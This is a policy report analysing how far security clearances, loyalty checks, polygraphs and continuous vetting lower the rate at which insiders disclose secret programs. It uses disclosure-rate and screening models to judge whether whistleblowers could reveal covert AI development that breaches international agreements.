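# How far security vetting and staff selection reduce disclosure from secret programs

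## What vetting is meant to prevent, and how disclosure is measured

Security vetting is how a state decides whom to trust with its secrets. Investigators look into a candidate's record, finances and foreign contacts, and an official then grants or refuses a clearance, which is formal permission to have access to secret material. Some states add a loyalty check, which tests allegiance to the state, a party or a leader rather than reliability. American rules have required both reliability and loyalty. According to the summary in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) list of *Executive Orders*, Executive Order 10450 of 1953 required government employees to be reliable, trustworthy and of "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States".

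Vetting is meant to keep out people who would give secrets away. This matters for the international agreements researchers have proposed to limit or forbid the most dangerous AI development, because a state that signed one might continue in secret. Its covert program would need insiders, meaning people whose work gives them knowledge of the program. Any of them could make a disclosure, which means deliberately giving evidence to someone outside who can act on it, whether an inspector, a journalist or a foreign government. Other governments would like to treat the absence of disclosures as a sign that no program exists. How far they can do so depends on how much the state reduced the chance of disclosure when it selected staff.

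### Why AI agreements lean on insiders

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found whistleblower protections in five of them. This is partly because satellites may miss smaller data centres. By the paper's account, they reliably find only those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Research is even harder to detect this way. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models came from work on fewer than eight such chips. The paper puts whistleblowers first among eight mechanisms for finding covert projects.

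Insiders also have practical advantages as a source. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list them among the methods a government can use without the suspected state's consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a whistleblower program would take less than a year to set up because it needs no new technology.

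The fullest treatment is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. All three exploit the difficulty of keeping a secret within a large group, and AI development has usually involved large groups. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini.

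Baker and colleagues write that the effectiveness of a whistleblower program is unclear because it "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices", and a violator might involve only a small group of well-vetted and closely watched people. They suggest rewards, asylum and training to encourage reporting, but doubt that these would overcome a determined effort to compartmentalise work and keep staff loyal. Wasil and colleagues identify much the same countermeasure, secrecy combined with a small organisation.

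Concealment makes it harder to keep the group small because it takes extra workers. A state that hides a data centre underground or tampers with monitoring devices needs builders and hardware specialists whom an open project could do without, and Baker and colleagues count them all as possible informants. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, as Scher expects, a program may need few human researchers, though it would still have leaders and people to run the buildings.

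### Four kinds of discloser

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to someone with the authority to deal with it, while a leaker gives secret material to the press. A recruited spy stays in the job and passes secrets to a foreign government, for money, out of conviction or under pressure. A defector leaves for another country and takes what they know with them.

The four kinds of disclosure are about equally useful to a verifier. A photograph of an undeclared data centre is just as valuable whether the sender wanted justice or money. Scher and Thiergart group spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and interviews together as human sources on secret AI projects. Unintentional leaks and interviews are not disclosures as defined above, because nobody sets out to reveal the secret. A verifier who also conducts interviews therefore has somewhat better odds of detecting a secret project than a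 count of disclosures implies.

*Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which set uniform American rules for access to classified information, requires employees to let investigators see their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. Investigators may use that consent if there is reason to think the person is passing secrets to a foreign power, if the person has heavy debts or unexplained wealth, or if the person had the opportunity to disclose something that a foreign power is known to have obtained. These grounds describe a recruited spy well but would identify few people who disclose secrets out of conscience.

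*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, of which intelligence was the most common. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive and 27% a financial one. The typical whistleblower was well educated, in their mid-forties, and doing well in the middle or upper ranks of a large organisation. Such a person would probably pass a background check. The sample is clearly biased, because it includes only famous and successful cases and leaves out spies who were never caught. It is evidence about the kind of person who blows the whistle, but it doesn't show how often people do so.

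US law distinguishes whistleblowers from leakers by who receives the information, a distinction that does not help a foreign verifier. *An overview of whistleblowing and whistleblower protections*, from the intelligence community's inspector general, describes lawful whistleblowing as getting the right information to the right people. Under the statute published on GovInfo, those people include the Director of National Intelligence, the inspector general and a supervisor in the employee's chain of command. Disclosures outside such channels fall under ODNI's *ICD 701 Unauthorized Disclosures* (2017), a directive on deterring, detecting and investigating leaks that does not change the protections for lawful disclosures. An insider who took doubts about a covert AI program to their own inspector general would therefore be a protected whistleblower, but other governments would learn nothing.

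*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would protect from retaliation anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation to the coalition of signatories or to any single member state. It would also offer asylum to the person and their family. A state that is already breaking the treaty has little reason to honour the ban on retaliation, so the asylum offer may be the more useful protection.

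### The disclosure rate

The disclosure rate, p, is the number of disclosures per insider per year. One insider holding the secret for one year is one person-year, so a program with N insiders that runs for T years has N × T person-years.

The chance that one insider stays silent for one year is 1 − p. If every insider has the same p, and each decides independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay silent throughout is (1 − p) multiplied by itself NT times. The chance of at least one disclosure is what remains:

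1 − (1 − p)^(NT) ≈ 1 − e^(−pNT)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The product pNT is the expected number of disclosures.

Suppose a program of 500 people runs for four years and p is 1 in 2,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over those 2,000 person-years, the expected number of disclosures is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If careful selection halves p, that chance falls to 39%. If it cuts p to a tenth, the chance is under 10%. Cutting the staff from 500 to 50 at the original p would have the same effect as cutting p to a tenth, which is why Baker and colleagues mention number and loyalty together.

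The assumption that p is the same for everyone is doubtful, because most people who hold a secret would never disclose it and a few would. Would-be disclosers are insiders who would disclose if they learned of the program and had a usable way to do so. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a would-be discloser with an even chance of disclosing in any year, and that the rest have no chance of disclosing. The average annual chance per person is still 1 in 2,000 at the start, but the chance of a disclosure over four years is about 37%, not 63%, because a staff of 500 more often than not includes no would-be disclosers. Time therefore helps the verifier less than the simple formula implies, and the result depends heavily on whether the screen catches one or two particular people. Shared motives also break the assumption that people disclose independently. When a single piece of news moves everyone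 in a team at once, disclosures come in clusters, which raises the chance of no disclosure at all for a given average rate.

Measuring p means dividing known disclosures by person-years, and both figures are uncertain. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a leak rate in 2016 from conspiracies that had come to light, which leaves out those that never did. Court records also miss most cases. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hundreds of Classified Leaks Under Review by IC Inspector General*, the inspector general's office had 375 case files on unauthorized disclosures under review in a report covering November 2011 to June 2012, and prosecutors could not pursue most of them. A foreign intelligence service with a source inside a program also has good reason to keep that secret. But many of the 375 files may concern fragments of information rather than the existence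 of a hidden program, so dividing them by the number of clearance holders would measure something other than p.

### From knowledge to a credible report

An insider's knowledge helps a verifier only if five things happen. The insider must know that the work breaks the agreement, think it wrong or have another motive to tell, decide to act despite the risk, and get the message out. Someone with the power to respond must then believe the message, so one that nobody believes does not count towards p. The rate is therefore the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, and halving any one of them halves p.

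Insiders often know that their work is secret without knowing what it is for. Baker and colleagues list the people who would have information about an undeclared data centre, from AI researchers and the officials who ordered it to maintenance crews, suppliers and procurement staff. An electrician on that list may know the building but not its purpose. They propose letting employees check the state's declarations against what they know of their own work, so that a person can expose a contradiction without understanding the whole project. In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's cases, though, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing.

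*Motive.* Vetting is best placed to affect this step, but its timing limits what it can do, because investigators judge a person before that person learns the secret. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which suggests that the discovery supplied much of the motive. A state can partly get round this by choosing people who already endorse its aims, which is the argument for testing loyalty as well as honesty.

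*Action.* More than 40% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers worried about retaliation, and between 57% and 67% suffered it. Because all of them went ahead, these figures don't show how many others kept quiet for the same reason, which would be more useful to know. Vetting may have some effect on the decision to disclose by favouring cautious people with settled careers, but punishment and surveillance affect it more directly.

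Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for secure communication do not protect someone who is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has compromised. They propose that all relevant staff regularly visit a building the verifier controls, so that no single visit stands out. A state is unlikely to send the staff of a project it denies having. The paper suggests that those who do attend could report that the group is incomplete, but they can do this only if they know who is missing.

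Vetting does not make a disclosure less credible. If anything, a senior official with a clearance is easier to believe than a contractor without one. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a surprise inspection requires credible information and the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could block an inspection of its own territory, but both would keep separate verification efforts and draw their own conclusions.

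### Four causes of a low rate

A low disclosure rate in a secret program could have several causes, so it does not by itself show that vetting worked. One possible cause is selection, the effect of who is in the program, which depends partly on who chose not to apply. Another is deterrence, the effect of fear of detection and punishment. Compartmentation may also lower the rate by dividing the work so that each person knows only the part they need. Socialization may lower it too, as people in the program develop habits of secrecy, form friendships and identify more with the mission.

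The United States applies all four measures to the same people. Under Executive Order 12968, nobody gets access to classified information without a favourable ruling on a background investigation, a demonstrated need to know the particular information, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Agencies must also run education programs for their cleared staff. An analyst who finds few disclosures among these people cannot tell from the count alone which measure is responsible.

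The distinction matters most when comparing secret programs with a commercial AI company, which could adopt some of these measures and not others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes clearance-like systems inside AI labs that do no classified work. A lab that divided up its projects and watched its staff closely might get much of the benefit of compartmentation and deterrence with its current employees, but the parts of the gap due to selection and socialization would remain.

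Compartmentation can also be counted twice. An analyst can leave everyone who does not know the program's purpose out of N, or keep them in and account for compartmentation in the first of the five steps. Leaving them out and also accounting for it in the first step makes the program look safer from exposure than it is.

Isolating the effect of selection would require comparing vetted and unvetted people under the same rules and the same threats, and states do not run their secret programs that way. Analysts can usually get only a cruder ratio, the disclosure rate among vetted staff of secret programs against the rate among unvetted staff elsewhere. That ratio mixes the effects of selection, deterrence, compartmentation and socialization. If the last three each lower the rate, the ratio gives an upper limit on what selection achieves. Socialization may not lower it, however, since long service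 can also produce disillusion.

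## How clearances and loyalty checks choose people

A state can choose only among the people who come forward. The United States publishes more than most countries about how it makes that choice, so its system is the main example here. An agency or contractor must first sponsor a candidate for a job that involves secrets. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers. Some agencies add a polygraph (lie detector) test. Finally, an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance.

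### Application and investigation

The questionnaire is Standard Form 86, or SF-86. It asks for up to ten years of addresses and jobs, and asks about foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and membership of groups that use violence against the government. According to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024), the White House budget office has approved a replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which merges SF-86 with the forms for less sensitive jobs. The government collected only about 300 of the new forms in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform, wants every candidate to use the new form by September 2027.

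The depth of the investigation depends on the job. Under standards that are replacing an older five-tier system, a moderate-tier investigation supports a Secret clearance, and a high-tier one supports Top Secret, access to the most restricted intelligence, and the Energy Department's Q clearance for nuclear work. The FBI began investigating under the new standards in April 2026, and other agencies have until the end of fiscal 2027. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of all investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Investigators check police, credit and employment records and interview the candidate. For the higher clearances, they also talk to former colleagues, neighbours and friends.

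Many new hires start work before their vetting is finished. Knouff (2026), writing for the government's personnel office in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, told agencies to make more use of preliminary determinations, which let a person start work based on early results. Thirteen agencies issued more than 144,000 of these in 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the following winter. Knouff adds that 34 agencies approved 102,100 cases in fiscal 2025 with software that reduces the need for human review. These figures cover many kinds of federal jobs, and a covert program would probably be more careful, so they are probably a poor guide to how strictly a state would screen a few hundred people for its most sensitive project.

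Most clearance holders never take a polygraph, but the test is routine in the intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that employees there must repeat it every few years to keep their clearances. A candidate who refuses a required test will normally fail the vetting. But adjudicators may not reject anyone solely on an examiner's reading of the charts, so the test affects formal decisions mainly through what candidates admit.

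Automated record checks now make up most of the vetting after entry. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Contractor staff must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years (DCSA, 2026).

### How adjudicators decide

Adjudicators apply ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, also called Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in June 2017. There are 13 guidelines:

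- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and foreign preference
- personal conduct, criminal conduct, and sexual behaviour
- finances, alcohol, drugs, and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology

Each guideline sets out a concern, the conditions that may disqualify a person, and the conditions that may outweigh them. The adjudicator looks at the "whole person", including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it, and how likely it is to happen again. One bad finding can be enough for a refusal, and any doubt counts against the candidate.

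An agency can waive a serious problem if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the risk. It can also clear someone despite a gap in the investigation, even if nobody interviewed the candidate. Congress has limited this discretion by barring agencies from clearing current users of illegal drugs. It also requires a waiver for the most sensitive programs if someone has spent a year or more in prison on a felony-length sentence.

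### Would the criteria stop a would-be discloser?

In its guideline on allegiance, which sounds the most relevant, ODNI acknowledges that there is "no positive test for allegiance". Adjudicators look for negative signs, such as support for espionage or terrorism, or sympathy with people who use illegal means to influence the government. Such sympathy could include a candidate's support for an unlawful blockade of a data centre, but not signing a petition against AI development. Few of the established employees who made up most of Beri and Baker's sample will have left evidence of such sympathy. The guideline also covers people who put another country's interests above those of the United States, which does not describe someone who thinks a secret program endangers everybody.

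Screening for foreign ties works better, at least against recruited spies and defectors. Adjudicators ask whether a relative, friend, business or property abroad could expose the candidate to pressure or divide their loyalty. Rejecting such people also keeps out some who would know whom to contact in another country, so it may reduce disclosures not motivated by foreign loyalty. The drawback is serious in a field that recruits internationally, because nearly all the people with family abroad would never have disclosed anything.

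Financial checks work in much the same way. Debts make a person easier to bribe, and unexplained wealth may mean that someone has already bribed them. Screening on finances should therefore make the rewards that Baker and colleagues suggest offering to informants less effective. It would do little to stop people who disclose out of conscience, which was by far the more common motive among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers.

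The guidelines on conduct and on handling information bear most directly on disclosure. Under the conduct guideline, adjudicators may count it against a candidate that they released an employer's proprietary information or broke a written commitment to an employer. Under the information guideline, they may count any deliberate disclosure of protected material to the media, including company secrets. A researcher who had broken a confidentiality agreement to warn the public about an AI lab would have trouble with both. The mitigating conditions in the information guideline are the passage of time, poor training, a good response to counselling, and inadvertence, and they do not include having acted in the public interest. An adjudicator could still consider motive under the whole-person test, but a principled motive might not help, since it makes a repeat more likely.

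The vetting criteria would stop many people who have already disclosed something. They are much weaker against people whose motive arises only when they learn what the program is. The guideline on outside activities goes slightly further, because adjudicators may object to paid or voluntary work for any organisation that analyses or publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. That could include an arms control group or an AI safety charity. But the candidate can usually resolve the problem by leaving the organisation while keeping the convictions that led them to join it.

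ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* lists foreign influence as the most common single reason that cases at intelligence agencies took more than a year, followed by finances. About two thirds of the delayed cases involved several issues.

Vetting mostly looks for signs of unreliability or foreign influence, not for strong conscience. SF-86 has no question about what a candidate would do if they discovered that their work broke the law or a treaty. Vetting may even favour conscientious people. ODNI writes that no amount of oversight can replace an individual's integrity, and adjudicators give credit to candidates who promptly correct their own omissions in good faith. The honesty that leads someone to correct a form may also make them reluctant to help a government lie to inspectors.

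### Refusal and appeal

A person who fails vetting can ask for the reasons and reply to them. Contractor employees can also have their cases reviewed under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), and an administrative judge can hear witnesses. Courts have rarely examined the merits of a refusal since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance.

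Agencies can also withdraw an employee's clearance in retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. Another ODNI directive lets federal and contractor staff appeal such retaliation, and the Department of Energy proposed in 2024 to write this protection into its own rules. Without it, an agency could select its staff by removing people as soon as they showed they were willing to object, which no entry check can reveal, though the people removed would still know what they had learned.

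### Loyalty programs

President Harry Truman began the best-known American attempt to test loyalty directly. His Executive Order 9835 of March 1947 had the FBI check the names of civilian federal employees against its files and investigate further if it found damaging information. Loyalty boards then decided whether there were reasonable grounds to think an employee disloyal to the US government. In 1951 Truman changed the test to reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty, which made dismissal easier. Membership of a group on the attorney general's list of subversive organisations, or "sympathetic association" with one, counted as evidence of disloyalty.

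By 1951 the loyalty boards had dismissed 212 people, and more than 2,000 had resigned. President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the program in 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which covered not only disloyalty but anything that might make a person a security risk, including drunkenness, drug addiction and what it called "sexual perversion". Officials removed thousands of gay men and lesbians on that last ground. Eisenhower told Congress in January 1954 that more than 2,200 people had left the government under the new program, but critics pointed out that the total combined resignations with dismissals unrelated to loyalty. His order is one of the authorities for today's guidelines, although ODNI now forbids adjudicators to draw an adverse conclusion from sexual orientation alone.

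Historians commonly estimate that the two programs screened more than 5 million people between 1947 and 1956, of whom about 2,700 were dismissed and 12,000 resigned. Some of those who resigned presumably had something to hide, and others did not want to face a board. The early program did badly at finding spies. Seth Richardson, who chaired its review board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that it had not uncovered a single case of espionage.

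These programs asked for loyalty to the government or the nation, but federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution, which makes ratified US treaties part of the supreme law of the land. An employee who found that a secret program broke such a treaty could reasonably think that the oath supported disclosure, even though the law would send them to an inspector general rather than a foreign inspector.

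China leaves less room for that conflict. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, puts secrecy work under Communist Party leadership. Employers must review people before giving them posts that involve secrets, and the staff must show good political quality as well as good conduct. The law grades them as core, important or general. All of them must sign a secrecy pledge and get approval to travel abroad, and for a period after they leave, the state restricts their travel and choice of job.

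Political review, or *zhengshen*, is also part of ordinary recruitment to the Chinese civil service. Reviewers consider a candidate's political attitudes and record, and for sensitive posts those of close relatives too. Under the Party's 2021 rules on civil service recruitment, they must look for commitment to the "two upholds", one of which is to uphold Xi Jinping's position as the core of the Party. The loyalty required is to the Party and, increasingly, to its leader. This review examines convictions much more directly than the American guidelines do, so it should exclude more known dissenters. But it will still pass people who have learned to give the expected answers, and loyal members who would be shocked by a particular program.

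Russia's 1993 Law on State Secrets keeps the Soviet Union's three grades of access. The first covers material "of special importance", the second top secret material, and the third secret material. The Federal Security Service investigates candidates for the upper two grades, while employers have generally handled the third. Officials can refuse someone who has a serious criminal record, lies on the application, has applied to emigrate, or has close relatives living permanently abroad. Clearance holders accept that they may be banned from foreign travel for up to five years. Most of these rules concern loyalty to the state, while the travel ban makes it harder to pass on secrets but does not change who wants to.

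Soviet checks were also less political than their reputation suggests when the state needed a person's skills. The physicist Andrei Sakharov never joined the Communist Party, yet he worked on nuclear weapons for 20 years. No entry check had identified him as a risk. The authorities removed his access in 1968 because his essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom had appeared abroad.

In the United States, some recent tests have moved towards loyalty to individual leaders, with questions that do not come from the 13 guidelines. The Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 added an essay question asking applicants for many federal jobs how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that FBI polygraph examiners had asked some senior employees whether they had ever said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash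 Patel.

Most of the new polygraph tests have been meant to find leakers. In March 2025 the Homeland Security secretary promised more tests to find employees who talked to the media, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), and the Pentagon announced polygraphs in its own leak inquiry. That summer The Spokesman-Review reported threats to test the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Joint Staff, whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later passed over for promotion. By October, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials had drafted but not approved a plan for non-disclosure agreements and random polygraphs at the Pentagon.

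The largest known round of polygraph tests came in 2026. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that investigators asked military officers and civilian employees in August whether they had given information to journalists, particularly about munitions shortages during the war with Iran. *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) cites two officials, themselves speaking anonymously about the inquiry, who said nobody failed the questions about leaking. The episode shows that long service and repeated vetting do not stop leaks about a controversial war. It is weaker evidence about a hidden program, because the war was publicly known and involved far more people.

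None of these systems tests for loyalty to a treaty. Where the state demands loyalty to a party or a leader, an insider who cares about the treaty has less official language for justifying disclosure. This may be the main way such checks affect a covert program differently from American ones, but no public data show how much difference it makes.

### How many people fail

In fiscal 2014 the National Security Agency denied 9.2% of clearances, the CIA 6.5% and the FBI 0.1%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*. The CIA also revoked 0.6%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned at the time that agencies reported differently and that their rates might not be comparable.

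In ODNI's fiscal 2017 report, three of ten unnamed intelligence agencies refused between 4.6% and 5.9% of candidates, one refused 2.6%, and the other six refused 0.2% or fewer. Some agencies reject unsuitable people in a general employment review, and if the personnel office cancels the case then, it is never counted as a clearance denial. Others consider everything at the clearance stage and so report more denials. The FBI's 0.1% probably reflects this kind of accounting more than leniency toward applicants.

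Even an accurate denial rate would be weak evidence of how much vetting reduces disclosure. If one applicant in 1,000 would disclose secrets, as in the earlier example, an agency that refuses 9.2% turns away 92 of those 1,000 people, at least 91 of whom would never have disclosed anything. If refusals are unrelated to willingness to disclose, they remove, on average, only 9.2% of would-be disclosers, which would hardly change the chance that a program stays secret.

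Less has been published since then. ODNI released its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) with the denial percentages blacked out. As of August 2022, this was still the latest such report, according to ClearanceJobs (2022), a recruitment site for cleared workers. The 2.9% rejection rate in the Performance Accountability Council's 2026 reports is the share of application packages that investigators returned for faults such as missing fingerprints, not the share of clearances denied.

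Figures for the size of the cleared population are easier to find. ODNI distinguishes people who are eligible, meaning an adjudicator has approved them, from people who are "in access", meaning they currently see classified material.

| Date | Eligible | In access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 4.27 million | not given | Federation of American Scientists |
| October 2013 | 5.1 million | not given | Federation of American Scientists |
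| October 2014 | 4.5 million | not given | Federation of American Scientists |
| October 2017 | 4.03 million | 2.83 million | ODNI |
| October 2019 | 4.24 million | 2.95 million | ODNI |
| Early fiscal 2026 | about 5.5 million | 2.2 to 2.4 million | ClearanceJobs |

The last row relies on Pentagon data, so it may not be counted on the same basis as the others. *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, by Jones on another recruitment site, cites ODNI for a total of only 3.7 million at the end of fiscal 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.5 million. People in access are the better denominator for a disclosure rate, because other eligible people are not currently learning secrets. Dividing by everyone eligible in 2026 would more than halve the rate.

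The official data have serious faults. GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported to ODNI for one quarter of fiscal 2024 against the agencies' own case records, and found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, 63% of the total. Most of the inaccurate ones were wrong by 50% or more. The statistics included the number of clearance holders at each agency. GAO did not choose the seven as a representative sample, but they report on more than 90% of clearance holders. GAO could not check whether the case records were right, so the true error could be larger. ODNI neither accepted nor rejected GAO's four recommendations, and in July 2026 GAO reported that ODNI had still not fixed the problem.

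### People who never apply

Denial rates cover only people whose cases reach a decision. American rules generally limit clearances to citizens, so many AI researchers are excluded but are missing from these rates. Others withdraw when they see the form, or take another job while they wait. Initial high-tier investigations took an average of 82 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, against a target of 45. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting.

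Some people don't apply because they object to the work, and this could matter more than anything investigators do. Suppose that would-be disclosers make up 1 in 1,000 of the people qualified for an agency's jobs and are half as likely as the others to apply. They would then make up about 1 in 2,000 applicants before vetting begins. Refusing applicants at random at the NSA's denial rate would achieve a smaller reduction.

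But candidates can object only to what they know about. Someone who dislikes intelligence or weapons work in general will avoid an agency that does it, but someone who would object only to breaking an AI agreement has no reason to stay away, because the state reveals the covert program only after clearing them. People with good alternatives are also more likely to drop out during a long investigation, whatever their principles. Some who remain will be committed to the mission, and others will need the job. No published figures show whether the people who drop out would have been more likely to disclose than those who stay.

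## How well screening and later checks find future disclosers

A screen lowers the disclosure rate only if it rejects would-be disclosers more often than it rejects other people. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of would-be disclosers it rejects. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else it rejects.

Suppose a fraction q of candidates are would-be disclosers. Those who pass the screen amount to q(1 − s) of the original pool, and everyone else who passes amounts to (1 − q)(1 − f). The share of would-be disclosers among the people who pass is therefore

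q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)] ≈ q × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

The approximation holds when q is small, because then nearly everyone who passes is harmless. Vetting then multiplies the original share by about (1 − s)/(1 − f).

A screen that rejects half of would-be disclosers and a tenth of everyone else reduces the share of would-be disclosers to 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of its original level. Cutting the share tenfold while still rejecting a tenth of everyone else requires rejecting 91% of would-be disclosers. If the screen rejects both groups at the same rate, the share does not change. If one candidate in 1,000 is a would-be discloser, as in the earlier examples, an unscreened staff of 500 has a 39% chance of including at least one. With a tenth of everyone else rejected, that chance falls to 24% if the screen rejects half of would-be disclosers and to 5% if it rejects 91%.

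Nobody can measure s directly, because an agency may find out about the would-be disclosers it let in but never learns what the people it rejected would have done. Rejection rates give a rough idea of what is plausible. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon office that hears contractors' clearance cases, saying that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Would-be disclosers probably make up less than 2% of people screened, so adjudicators who reject 2% could in principle catch them all, but they would have to be very good at recognising them. If adjudicators were ten times as likely to reject a would-be discloser as anyone else, s would be about 0.2, and the share of would-be disclosers among those cleared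 would fall by only 18%.

The 98% figure includes both newcomers and people who already had clearances, so adjudicators probably reject more than 2% of newcomers. Some rejections are also mistakes. Over the previous year, Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 draft explanations of why the government meant to refuse or revoke a clearance, and threw out 90 as factually or legally wrong.

A program that needs 500 people can reject a much larger share of candidates than a system that clears millions, and this helps even when the test is poor. Suppose investigators' scores for would-be disclosers and for everyone else form two overlapping bell curves, and a would-be discloser scores worse than a randomly chosen other candidate only 60% of the time. Rejecting the worst-scoring 10% of ordinary candidates then cuts the share of would-be disclosers among those accepted by 9%, while accepting only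 the best-scoring 5% cuts it by 55%. National denial rates may therefore understate what a small program could achieve. But choosing 500 staff this way takes 10,000 qualified candidates, and Scher puts the world's supply of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. A state could be this selective about guards and electricians more easily than about researchers.

### The polygraph

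Researchers have measured the polygraph's errors more thoroughly than those of any other vetting tool. The machine records heart rate and other bodily changes while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimates the results of testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a liar's charts look more deceptive than a truthful person's nine times out of ten. The agency can set the threshold for failing the test to catch most spies or to clear most loyal employees.

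| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who fail per spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |
| Spies among those who pass, as a share of the original rate | 24% | 80% |

The last row applies the formula above to the council's numbers and assumes that the agency removes everyone who fails the polygraph. The council instead recommended using a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, if agencies used the test at all. Doctors follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

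The National Research Council thought an accuracy index of 0.90 was generous for polygraph screening. The middle half of results from 52 laboratory datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91, but the subjects were mostly volunteers lying about a staged crime. All 57 studies behind the council's estimates concerned specific incidents, whereas screening questions are vaguer. An employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know what counts, and the council found no agency with clear, stable criteria for judging the answers. It also warned that a trained spy might learn to control the responses a polygraph measures. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, and Ana Montes, a defence analyst who worked for Cuba, passed one in 1994.

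The test is supposed to detect lies, but a candidate who has not yet learned of a covert program has no disclosure to lie about. If future disclosers fail only as often as everyone else, s equals f and the test does no better than chance at screening them out. The council similarly asked whether a job applicant's past drug use, or lying about it, predicts future spying.

Later research has not resolved the dispute over accuracy. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, pooled studies in 2011 and reported about 89% accuracy for tests on a single incident and 85% for the multiple-issue formats that more closely resemble screening, excluding inconclusive results. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer evidence in 2019 and found it still too weak to change the council's conclusion. In 2026, Scher still relied on the 2003 study to state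 that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool.

Polygraphs may still reduce disclosure even if the test itself detects no one. The council thought they probably deter some violations, discourage some risky people from applying, and prompt confessions. These effects depend on whether people believe the test works. Agencies that fail very few people probably get most of the polygraph's benefit from these effects, because such a lenient test catches few violators who don't confess. The council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead officials to neglect other precautions.

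Scher proposes using lie detection to find covert projects rather than protect them, in interviews with researchers and officials who might know about one. Errors would matter less there, because a suspicious result would only lead inspectors to investigate further.

### Continuous evaluation

Until recently, American investigators re-examined people with clearances every five to ten years. Continuous evaluation, which the US government now calls continuous vetting, checks them between those reviews or replaces the reviews. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* describes automated searches of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. When a search produces an alert, DCSA staff check whether it is valid and serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators may help the person deal with the problem, or suspend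 or revoke the clearance.

DCSA is still adding data sources to the system. In April 2026 it began enrolling contractor staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new entries in a person's criminal record. DCSA started with people whose fingerprints it had held since May 2018.

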